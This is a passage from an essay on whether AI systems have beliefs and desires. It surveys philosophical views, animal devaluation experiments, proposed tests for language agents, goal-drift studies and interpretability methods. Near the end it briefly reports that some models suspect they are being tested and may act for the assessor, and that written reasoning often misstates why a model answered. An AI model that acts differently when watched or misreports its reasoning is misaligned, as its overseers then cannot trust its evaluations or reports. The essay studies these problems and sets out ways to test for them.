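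Dung objects that this shows only goal-directed control, the psychologists' term for model-based control. In his agency profile, such control raises a system's score for goal-directedness but not its score for intentionality, the dimension that covers acting for reasons. He points out that the human brain also calculates the outcomes of movements in ways the person can't reflect on or experience. When someone reaches for a cup, her motor system may compare possible paths for her arm, but those calculations are not her reasons for reaching. Dung infers that a reason has to belong to the whole agent.

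The comparison with the motor system is less damaging than it appears. We deny that the calculations about the arm are the woman's reasons partly because she has other states, such as thirst, that explain why she reached. R-Max has no separate beliefs and desires that explain what it does. Dung therefore needs to explain what would belong to R-Max as a whole if its calculations don't.

His own proposal is that beliefs, together with the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, are enough for acting intentionally, but he leaves open whether they are necessary. Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding by intentional action, so much of the disagreement is about the word "reason". Both accept that a model-based planner chooses an action because it represents what the action will lead to. Newen and Starzak's conditions help settle whether the planner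 can use its information flexibly enough for that information to count as belief.

### Is predictive success enough?

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this definition, we find out what ChatGPT wants by comparing how well different hypotheses predict its actions. If it wanted to continue text as accurately as possible, it would often follow a question with more questions, as exam papers on the internet do, but it usually answers. The hypothesis that it wants to help the user predicts this better. That hypothesis does worse when the user asks for instructions for making a weapon and ChatGPT refuses, so an interpretationist would add a desire to avoid harm.

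Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether beliefs predict behaviour in this way. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of deception, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case, a model answered three questions about how likely something was and made 13 decisions that depended on it. If the model acts on a belief, a single number *z*, its degree of belief, should predict all 16 responses. For yes-or-no decisions Smolin and Wilder used the formula

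logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). They estimated α and β separately for each decision. A model could therefore need more confidence for one decision than for another, but a higher degree of belief always had to make "yes" more likely.

Some of the prompts described the same decision in different words. In one, the rule was to say yes if the probability *p* of an event was above a third. In another, missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In a third, a bet would gain 2 points if the event happened and lose 1 if it didn't. The bet is worth taking when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, which is also when *p* is above a third.

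For the most capable models, the value of *z* inferred from some responses predicted the others well, putting cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable and often had a higher confidence threshold for betting than for the same decision worded differently. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder compared, these differences largely disappeared.

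These results weaken the objection that language models answer too inconsistently to have beliefs. They are weaker evidence about desires, because the prompts told the models what to aim for. The results also cover only single decisions. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. The beliefs therefore belonged partly to the individual run, not only to the weights.

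Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that the models believe anything. The classic argument for denying it uses Ned Block's 1981 example of a lookup-table machine. The machine stores every possible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a message, it finds the conversation so far and prints the reply stored beside it. It could talk about the weather as sensibly as any person, and it would do well on Smolin and Wilder's test. Yet it never works anything out, and hardly anyone thinks it would have beliefs.

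An interpretationist can add conditions such as the Reality Requirement. This excludes the machine if people deliberately chose each reply, but not if someone filled in the table at random and the replies turned out, by an enormous coincidence, to be sensible. Functionalists and representationalists have a simpler reason to exclude the machine. In a person, the belief that it is raining affects whether she takes an umbrella, what she tells a friend and whether she waters the garden. The machine has separate entries for conversations about these things and no common state that influences them all.

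No one could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not machines of this kind, because they have limited room for memorising and produce text that was not in their training data. A real system that responds sensibly to a vast range of inputs must use some kind of shortcut. This might be a set of beliefs or, as some sceptics about language models suspect, a large collection of rules of thumb that work near familiar examples and fail elsewhere.

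This suggests treating predictive success as evidence of beliefs instead of as a definition of them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) proposes revising Dennett's view in this way. List argues that if we can explain a system well by treating it as an intentional agent, and especially if we can't explain it adequately otherwise, we have good evidence that it is one. He compares this with gravity, which physicists believe in because it explains how things move, although explaining this well is not what makes gravity real. Such evidence can mislead, so a system we can explain well in this way might still not be an intentional agent.

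On List's version, Block's machine is like the licence holder who can't drive, because in both cases good evidence supported a false conclusion. List also answers the objection that an AI system is "really" just an algorithm. A person is "really" a collection of cells, but nobody can explain why people vote as they do by describing their neurons. Similarly, it can be correct to describe an AI system as an algorithm at one level and in terms of beliefs and goals at another.

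The comparison with gravity also shows where the argument could fail. An explanation is well supported only to the extent that it does better than competing ones, and there is a competing explanation for the behaviour of language models that doesn't apply to thermostats or mice. The models learned from text by people who had beliefs and desires, so they may reproduce the patterns of those people's behaviour without having beliefs and desires themselves. On List's account, a goal controls an action if the system would not have acted without the goal, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. An assessor can therefore vary the supposed goal and see whether the action changes accordingly. If the behaviour depends more on how closely a situation resembles the training text than on the goal, the explanation in terms of goals is weaker.

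### Derived intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought is about something, which is a broader idea than having an intention. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models have only a derived form of it. If a woman sees a dog in the yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but it has meaning only for the people who use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived.

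He puts language models in the same category as the thermometer. They learn which tokens tend to follow which, without contact with the things the tokens stand for. When a model writes, it calculates probabilities and draws a token at random, which he says is no more a choice than any other random event. Reasoning models produce more steps, but each step comes from the same process. He reaches the same conclusion about models that also process images, because they still rely heavily on patterns in text. His main conclusion is that language models aren't morally responsible. Moral responsibility requires much more than belief, but if he is right about intentionality, language models don't have beliefs either.

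The argument is a particular problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's use of Fodor. They relied on the fact that the sentences in the party planner's memory have meanings, but the words on a shopping list also have meanings, and the list has no beliefs. Unlike the list, the planner reads its own sentences and acts on them. Even so, English speakers' understanding of those sentences isn't enough to make them meaningful for the planner.

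The most promising candidate is learning. Many philosophers think that a state represents something when it has the function of carrying information about it, and that a history of selection can create such functions. A frog's brain state may represent flies, even though bees sometimes trigger it, if evolution preserved it because it helped frogs catch flies. A frog that snaps at a bee has then made a mistake. Millière and Buckner report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on people's ratings can also create such functions in a language model. If raters reward true answers, training favours internal states that help the model get the facts right, and those states can be wrong about the world. On this view, a system doesn't need a body or a camera to represent the world.

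Keshet's description of training fits pretraining much better than reinforcement learning. He writes that models don't sample their own outputs during training, but in reinforcement learning they do, and the rewards for those outputs change the weights. This removes one of the differences he relies on, though it doesn't prove that the resulting states have intrinsic intentionality. Random sampling doesn't settle whether they have it either, just as it didn't for the person who let a random device choose between plans.

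*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) raises another difficulty for the idea that all the meaning is borrowed. Lederman and Mahowald show how even new text could inherit its meaning from the human text behind it, but such inheritance is harder to explain when a model uses a new name for a new thing. Suppose a coding agent finds an unknown fault in a program, calls it "the Tuesday bug" and uses that name in later reports. Nobody had used the name for that fault before. If the agent intended to refer to the fault, that would explain how the name got its meaning, and an interpretationist can accept that the agent had this intention.

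Someone who rejects interpretationism need not accept this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Ruth Millikan's theory that words can be about things because of the functions language has. Jumbly Grindrod uses it to argue that a model's words do refer. But the words could refer in this way without the model meaning anything by them, so the theory doesn't support claims about the model's mind. Likewise, the Tuesday bug might have a name even if no one intended to name it.

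### Views that require consciousness

On some theories, a system needs conscious experience to have beliefs or desires. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief involves tendencies to act, think and feel. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge will go there for milk, infer that she needn't buy any and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. An unconscious system could have only the tendencies to act and think. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on Schwitzgebel's view, such a system would be a borderline believer. On the stricter hedonic theory of desire, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so a system without experience wants nothing.

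Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief and desire do not require consciousness. Someone could want to keep a promise purely out of duty, with no prospect of pleasure. If intelligent aliens arrived, we could plausibly learn what they believed and wanted before we knew whether they were conscious. Lederman and Mahowald also emphasise that interpretationism does not require consciousness.

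The promise is a good counterexample to the hedonic theory, but the aliens are less decisive. Observers might describe the aliens as believers because they assume the aliens have experiences, and might stop doing so if they learned otherwise.

*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes a further argument, from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, about welfare. They imagine a being that works exactly like a person but experiences nothing, then give it a single unchanging experience of a plain white field. The being is now conscious, but this doesn't seem to affect whether satisfying its desires is good for it. One could similarly argue that the white field would not turn its other states into beliefs. Schwitzgebel could agree, because he has specific experiences in mind, such as surprise at the empty fridge. On his view, an assessor who can't tell whether a system is conscious can still learn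 a good deal from how it acts and reasons, since these determine whether it is even a borderline case.

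## Behavioural tests for beliefs and desires

Rats can't tell anyone what they believe or want, so animal psychologists have had to infer this from what rats do. In *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restated their 1990 standard that we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief that the action causes some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, which presents a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these two requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

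Outcome devaluation is a test for desire. Experimenters lower the value of an outcome and observe whether an animal cuts back on the action that leads to it before retrying that action. Contingency degradation is a test for belief, in which they break the link between the action and the outcome and observe whether the animal cuts back. Both tests carry over to AI systems with some changes.

### The experiments on animals and people

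*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes the classic experiments by Balleine and Dickinson. Rats learned to press a lever and to pull a chain. One action earned sucrose and the other food pellets.

To devalue an outcome, the experimenters let a rat eat its fill of one of the two foods. They then let it choose between the lever and the chain, neither of which now delivered anything. The rats clearly preferred the action that had earned the other food. Withholding the food was essential, because a rat that kept receiving pellets it didn't want could have learned from this to press the lever less. A rat that avoids the lever without such a lesson must have combined two things it learned separately, namely that the lever brings pellets and that it has had enough of them.

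To degrade a contingency, the experimenters gave the rats one of the foods freely, so that they were just as likely to receive it whether or not they performed the action that produced it. The rats then performed that action less often but did not reduce the other action.

A rat might also work less because free food is distracting or filling. In *Controlling one's world*, Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021) controlled for this in marmosets, which touched a screen to earn juice. In one example, a touch brought strawberry juice with probability 0.1 in any given second, and free strawberry juice arrived with probability 0.067. In the comparison session, a touch brought blackcurrant juice with the same probability as before, and the free juice was still strawberry. The marmosets touched the screen less only when the free juice was the same kind they were working for. If they had been tracking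 only the total amount of juice, they could not have told the two sessions apart.

Experimenters can also ask people what they think their actions cause. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) had 27 healthy people and 27 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder press a space bar for rewards of 25 pence. After each two-minute block, the participants rated how far pressing caused the reward, from −100 (always prevented it) to 100 (always caused it). In the blocks below, a second with a press always had a 0.6 chance of a reward.

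| Chance of reward in a second without a press | Healthy people: seconds with a press | Healthy people: judgement | Patients: seconds with a press | Patients: judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 56 | 56% | 54 |
| 0.3 | 38% | 22 | 53% | 33 |
| 0.6 | 29% | 10 | 38% | 8 |

Healthy people still pressed in 29% of seconds when pressing made no difference, probably in part because it carried no penalty. An assessor should therefore look for the action to become less frequent, not to stop. The patients knew about as well as the healthy people what pressing did, but they pressed significantly more at intermediate contingencies. Someone can describe what an action does accurately without acting accordingly, so asking a language agent whether a command works is not enough. The assessor also needs to watch whether the agent keeps using the command.

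### Working through devaluation

Suppose a left lever brings pellets and a right lever brings sugar water, and both foods have a value of 1. The value of pellets then drops to 0 while the learner is away from the levers.

| | Value of left lever | Value of right lever | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either learner, before the change | 1 | 1 | Either lever |
| Model-based learner, after the change | 0 | 1 | Right lever |
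| Model-free learner, after the change | 1 | 1 | Either lever |

The model-based learner works out that the left lever is worth nothing, because it leads to pellets and pellets are worth nothing. The model-free learner has stored only the number 1 for each lever. If pellets keep coming and this learner corrects half of its error after each press, its value for the left lever falls to 0.5 after one press and 0.25 after two. It soon behaves like the model-based learner, so only choices made before this feedback can distinguish the two.

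When the levers deliver nothing, a model-free learner that is still learning will lower the value it assigns to whichever lever it presses. It will press less overall, but on average it will not come to prefer the right lever. The assessor should therefore compare presses on the two levers instead of counting total presses.

Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, credit Daw and colleagues with proposing that habits work like model-free reinforcement learning and goal-directed actions like model-based learning. The match is not exact, and *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* objects that no coherent theory explains how the two systems work and interact, and that researchers use both terms in confusing ways. An assessor of an AI system can avoid part of this dispute, because a devaluation test is informative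 whatever the mechanism is called. A system that passes has used information about the outcome that its past rewards for the action did not contain.

### Working through contingency degradation

The strength of the link between an action A and an outcome O is the difference between the chance of the outcome with the action and the chance without it:

ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A)

Suppose pressing a lever brings food half the time, and food never comes without a press. Then ΔP = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If the experimenter adds free food in half of the periods without a press, ΔP = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Pressing no longer makes food more likely, although food still follows half of all presses. A system that merely strengthens whatever it was doing when food arrived will keep pressing.

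However, some model-free learners will also pass the contingency degradation test. If a learner also stores a value for waiting, free food raises that value from 0 to 0.5. If the effort of each press subtracts 0.1, pressing is worth only 0.4, so the learner comes to prefer waiting without representing food. Contingency degradation is therefore weak evidence of belief unless the system also passes a devaluation test. *Hierarchical Action Control* calls an action goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both contingency degradation and devaluation. The marmosets' control session also helps, because a learner that records only amounts of reward and values both juices equally would respond less in both sessions.

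### What a failure means

A system can fail a devaluation test without lacking beliefs or desires. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that learned to work for sucrose solution while hungry. When experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats' behaviour changed only if they had already had sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. *Animal emotion* reports a similar result from Balleine in 1992. Well-fed rats learned to press for unfamiliar foods, and hunger did not make them press more until they had tasted those foods while hungry. The rats had to learn what a food was worth to them in their new state. Before concluding that an AI system has failed, an assessor should offer it a direct choice between the two outcomes. If it still chooses the supposedly worthless one half of the time, the procedure did not make that outcome worth less to the system than the other.

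Balleine reports in *Corticostriatal Intrusions* that rats' actions respond to both tests early in training but lose this sensitivity with continued practice. The same rat can therefore pass with a new action and fail with a familiar one. Because a test result describes how a system controls a particular action, a coding agent that fails on a routine it has performed thousands of times should get a second test on a less familiar task.

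Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can show that an animal lacks beliefs, because one can always revise some background assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this, but reply that some results have to count against beliefs and desires. Otherwise people could also use beliefs and desires to explain why a sunflower turns toward the light. They describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual stimulus because it had learned that the stimulus signalled food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pigeon eventually stopped, the food returned, and the food's return made it peck again. It went through the full cycle twice in 40 trials. A pigeon acting on a belief about what pecking did would not have resumed just when not pecking had started to bring food.

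In the pigeon's usual environment, pecking at signs of food works well and looks sensible. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that researchers can tell the two kinds of behaviour apart only where actions have unusual consequences. This applies even more to AI systems, because developers train them on an enormous range of situations and reward sensible-looking behaviour in many of those situations.

### Testing a reinforcement learner

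An assessor could train a learner in a simulated room with two buttons, one that dispenses red tokens and one that dispenses blue. Collecting a token of either colour earns 1 point. The learner then spends time in a second room that has tokens but no buttons, where red tokens earn nothing. Finally, it returns to the buttons, with learning switched off and the dispensers empty. A model-based learner should press the blue button from the start. A simple model-free learner will have lowered the value it assigns to picking up red tokens, but not the value it assigns to pressing the red button.

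With a neural network, the difference may be less clear. The values it assigns to different situations depend on shared weights, so learning that red tokens are worthless could also lower the value it assigns to the red button. The assessor can check this with a second red button that has never dispensed anything. If the network also avoids that button, it has probably just learned to avoid red things.

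A more serious problem arises if token values changed during training and the learner could see them on a display. A model-free network could then learn the rule "press the button whose colour has the higher number". It would pass every devaluation test that used the display, without predicting what either button does. The values should therefore stay fixed until the test, or the test should use a kind of change that did not occur in training.

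For contingency degradation, the dispenser could give a blue token after half of all presses, then also start giving one in half of the periods without a press. In a control run, the free tokens would be red. The assessor should impose a small penalty for each press and record how much experience the learner needs before it presses less often. If developers have switched off learning and the system has no memory, it cannot respond to the new free tokens, and the assessor can only test the system together with its training process.

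Simple artificial systems can pass the devaluation test. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* presents a computer model of the rat brain in which seeing a lever activates a representation of the food, rather than triggering pressing directly. How strongly the representation is activated depends on whether the simulated animal is hungry, and the representation influences the animal's choice. The model shows that a system needs few parts to meet the desire criterion, and that this criterion is much less demanding than Butlin's requirement that a system be able to revise its desires.

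### Testing a language agent

Experiments on people can be simpler, because an experimenter can change the value of an outcome by announcing it. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, a study of people with psychosis, participants tilted a vending machine left or right with a joystick and learned which snack each movement produced. They had to answer six test questions in a row correctly. The experimenters then told them that one snack was worth fewer credits than before and let them tilt the machine without showing what came out.

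A language agent could do the same with two commands that have meaningless names. It would learn by trying them that one produces copper and the other zinc, each worth one credit. The assessor would then send it a message that copper is worth nothing, without mentioning the commands. If the agent's next commands mostly produce zinc, it has combined what it learned from experience with what it has just read. The assessor should swap the names and metals in half of the runs, in case the model favours one of the words for some other reason.

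A contingency degradation test can also resemble ordinary work. Suppose an agent looks after a server that sometimes stalls. At first, restarting the server fixes it half the time, and it never recovers without a restart. Later, it also recovers in half of the periods when the agent waits, so restarting no longer helps. If each restart interrupts other users, the agent should now restart the server less often. In the control version, a different server starts to recover unaided, which gives the agent no reason to treat the first one differently. An agent that restarts the first server less in both versions may only be responding to a general improvement.

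These tests don't require retraining the agent, because the new information can be added to its record of the session. The results then apply to the language agent with that record, not to the weights alone.

### One belief behind many responses

The animal tests examine one action at a time. A belief should also influence many different responses. Smolin and Wilder tested this by using a single number to predict a model's three probability reports and 13 decisions about each case. They used one set of cases to estimate how each response depends on this number. For each new case, they inferred the number from the three reports and used it to predict all the decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

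The predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in highly capable models' responses. They accounted for much less in weaker models, and their accuracy broadly rose with general capability. As the inferred belief rose, weak models became only slightly and erratically more likely to answer yes, while strong models came closer to a sharp threshold, answering no below it and yes above it.

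Smolin and Wilder then made the task harder. They fitted their statistical model to two of the three ways of wording a decision and predicted responses to the third. They also fitted it to two subject areas and predicted responses in the remaining one, for instance using data on kidney disease and social science experiments to predict decisions about werewolves. The predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation for the most capable models, but became much less accurate for weaker ones. This is the most impressive part of the study, because separate habits for separate kinds of question would probably not transfer so well.

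Asking the best models for a probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. One question may therefore be enough to measure such a model's belief, but an assessor should not rely on a single question with a weak model.

One part of the study resembles outcome devaluation, because the payoffs changed while the evidence about a patient stayed the same. The bet, for example, had four versions, with gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points against a loss of 1. The thresholds for accepting were therefore 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, so a model that puts the probability at 12% should accept the last two bets and decline the first two. Of the three models whose thresholds were compared, GPT-5.6 Terra had thresholds closest to those in its instructions, and the small model Gemma 3 4B had the furthest.

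Smolin and Wilder conclude that early language models are not necessarily best viewed as having beliefs, but that it is useful to view highly capable ones that way. The contrast is between weak and strong models more than between old and new ones, since Gemma 3 4B is weak largely because it is small. The figures may also overstate how well Llama 3.1 70B, one of the weaker models, did, because they kept a case only if the model gave a usable answer to all 16 prompts, and Llama did so in only 63% of the werewolf cases.

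Because these beliefs are partly specific to each run, responses that followed one line of reasoning helped to predict responses that followed another, but generally not as well as responses from the same line did. An assessor who measures an agent's belief in one session should therefore measure it again before predicting what the agent will do in the next.

Consistent answers may not be enough to show that a system has beliefs. Suppose a hospital's risk calculator computes a patient's probability of kidney disease from the same profile every time and compares it with whatever threshold the user enters. A single number would predict all its responses perfectly, yet few people would say that the calculator believes anything. Language models do much more, since they apply the same estimate to unfamiliar wording and many subjects. But the study mostly shows that their separate answers are consistent,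 not that they revise a lasting belief. An assessor could test for this by telling a model partway through a session that one item in the patient's record is wrong. If the model has a belief about the patient, all 16 responses should shift together.

### Does an agent keep its goal?

Desires usually outlast a single choice. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. They had language agents act as portfolio managers at an imaginary firm and gave them a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. At each step, representing a quarter of a year, the agents could buy and sell stocks.

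In one setting, the agents spent 30 steps under pressure to pursue profit instead of lower emissions. They received emails in which dissatisfied stakeholders argued for higher returns, and favourable news stories about more profitable rivals, but no message included a direct instruction to change goals. The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one without pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The researchers also reversed the goals, giving agents profit as the original goal and pressuring them to lower emissions.

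All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Drift fell sharply when the prompt emphasised that this was the agent's only goal. More capable models were not always more stable. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while smaller models from the same families scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the difference between the two goals came from the wording of the messages or from the models' own preferences. If it came from preferences, some of the "drift" was the models returning to a goal they had learned in training, despite the prompt.

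Another setting tested whether agents could return to a goal after setting it aside. Their instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a target and then switch to reducing emissions. The switch was harder the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the ones it held. Agents were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks than at not buying more of them.

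To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

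An agent that keeps profitable stocks because it has done so for 64 quarters looks rather like a rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit. But the agent's habit lies in its transcript, so a fresh conversation would remove it. Unlike the patients who knew that pressing was pointless, the models that had drifted furthest usually stated a goal that had also drifted when asked at the end of a run. They may have inferred that goal from what they had been doing.

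These tasks were already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Arike and colleagues advise against using them to compare later models. The design is still useful, because finishing a long task only shows that an agent can keep a goal when everything around it supports that goal.

### Passing for the wrong reasons

Language models are trained on many descriptions of people who stop working for things they no longer want, and probably on accounts of Balleine's experiments with rats. A model could therefore pass a devaluation test by predicting what a person would do. This would not necessarily rule out an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, because the best way to predict a person may be to represent what she wants and what her actions lead to. But the model might equally be recognising a familiar kind of story and completing it.

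Tests with unusual consequences help to distinguish these possibilities. An assessor could set up a help desk that answers only if the agent goes ten steps without asking for help, like the schedule the pigeon failed on. People would usually ask again. An agent that learns to wait, and keeps waiting once this has worked, is responding to the effects of its actions. Using made-up outcomes with made-up values also makes it harder for the agent to rely on remembered examples.

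The prompt also often supplies the goal, as it did in all of Arike and colleagues' experiments. If an agent seeks zinc because its instructions tell it to earn credits, the devaluation test shows that it can connect means to ends, but gives little evidence that it wants credits. A test with no stated goal gives better evidence of what the agent wants. Suppose an agent in such a test keeps choosing a command that leads to creative writing over one that leads to filling in forms. The assessor could then tell the agent that the commands' outcomes have been swapped. If the agent switches commands before trying either again, it prefers the writing rather than the command.

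Some recent models say they suspect they are being tested, and an agent that suspects a devaluation test may do what it thinks the assessor wants to see. Hiding the test inside routine work, as in the example of the stalled server, should make this less likely. The assessor can also run an openly labelled version of the same test. If the agent stops restarting the server only in the labelled version, it may know what restarting does, but that knowledge does not control its ordinary work.

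## Looking for beliefs, goals and plans inside the system

The same behaviour can have very different causes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a driver, Maha, whose partner asks her to collect their children from school on her way home. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map of the area, tried every road until she found the school, or had a habit of turning right that happened to lead there. If she arrives home without them, she may still have had a perfect map but found every route blocked by roadworks. Behavioural tests of AI systems leave similar doubts, and looking inside the system can reduce them.

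Researchers have much better access to a neural network than to a brain. With the weights, they can read every number the network computes, change any of them and run the same input again. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. An internal test has to answer three questions in order:

1. Is the information present? If nothing in Maha's head carries information about where the school is, she has no map to use.
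2. Does the system use the information? Maha may know the way and still be turning right out of habit.
3. Does the information play the role of a belief, a goal or a plan? A state can affect behaviour without doing any of these jobs, as tiredness does.

### The aim of the search

Interpretability is the practice of explaining what AI systems do in terms people can understand. Much of it looks for concepts, such as a pattern of activity that stands for earthquakes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that finding concepts is not enough, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. He argues that a complete account needs propositional interpretability, which looks for attitudes, such as belief or desire, toward whole propositions, such as that there has been an earthquake.

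Chalmers calls the long-term aim "thought logging". A separate program would take a full description of an AI system's computations and list the system's most important attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers deliberately uses a broad notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. A complete log of a system's attitudes would therefore not prove that the system is an intentional agent. People with rival theories of belief and desire could apply them to the facts it records.

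Most theories explain what a mental state is about by the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. On the first idea, a state represents fire if it carries information about fire, as smoke does. Goldstein and Levinstein connect probes, which test for information, with this idea. They see no special barrier to language models representing the world if carrying information is enough. On the second idea, a state represents fire if it leads the system to act in ways that suit a fire. Researchers can test for this kind of use with experiments that change the state.

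### Reading information with probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an early layer of a translation model carries information about the language of its input. She gives the model thousands of English and French sentences, records the layer's activations and trains a probe to guess the language from these numbers alone. If the probe also guesses correctly for new sentences, the activations carry the information. The amount is the reduction in uncertainty:

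I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the language before the probe's guess, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after it. If half the sentences are French, H(X) is 1 bit. A probe that is right 90% of the time for each language leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it has recovered about 0.53 bits.

A powerful probe can mislead researchers because it may work out an answer that the model itself could not extract. They therefore prefer small probes. Yetman compares a small probe to a child on a scavenger hunt and the model to an adult, who can surely follow any clues the child can. But a small probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello, and found that only nonlinear probes could tell black pieces from white ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues later succeeded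 with a simpler linear probe by having it classify each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies the feature it is meant to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true. These probes were over 80% accurate on one set of common facts. When the researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had probably picked up a feature that accompanies truth only in simple affirmative sentences. As Yonatan Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a probe's score depends on the probe and its data as well as on the model.

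Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. To train a probe for the position of a wall, a researcher needs examples labelled with where the wall really is. Chalmers points out that nobody has comparable labels for a system's goals.

### Finding out whether the system uses the information

To test whether a system uses an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the system's behavior changes. In activation patching, they run a model on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If the output changes to match the copied activations, those activations affect it. In the Othello network, researchers edited the activations so that a probe would read one player's piece as the other's, and the network then predicted moves that fit the altered board.

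Changing an internal state should also affect the behaviour that depends on the information the state is thought to carry. For example, erasing whether a subject was singular or plural made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects. If the model had only become worse at telling dogs from horses, the researchers would have misidentified the state.

An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places, so that changing one copy makes no difference. Yetman recommends running the model repeatedly and changing different states each time.

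Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can edit this text too. It is already in sentences, so it needs no decoding, but Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that it is often an inaccurate account of why a model gave its answer. Researchers don't have to trust the text to run the experiment, which tests only whether the text affects what the model does next.

| Method | What the researcher does | What success shows | What it leaves open |
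|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small classifier on recorded activations | The activations carry the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from another run | These activations affect the output | Which of the facts they carry made the difference |
| Edit to written reasoning | Changes the text or replaces it with reasoning from another run | The text affects the next action | Whether the text accurately describes how the model decides |

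### What makes a state a belief, a goal or a plan

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to some degree:

- Accuracy. The state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence. It gives the same answer to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it works for combinations of sentences.
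- Uniformity. The same way of decoding it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use. The model relies on it in deciding what to write.

An experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues shows how a state can meet some of these requirements and not others. They located activity in a language model that led it to say that the Eiffel Tower was in Paris, and altered the model so that it said Rome. The model then also told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone who believed this would. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The model used the altered state in other answers, but the state was less coherent than a person's belief would normally be.

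Goals need a different test from beliefs, because a goal can't be accurate or inaccurate. If a researcher finds a state in a maze-walking agent that represents the goal of reaching the exit, replacing it with one for reaching a key should redirect the agent toward the key in any maze, without changing its beliefs about where the walls are. A plan should contain several future steps, and changing one of them in advance should change what the agent does when it reaches that step.

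### A language model finds its way through a grid

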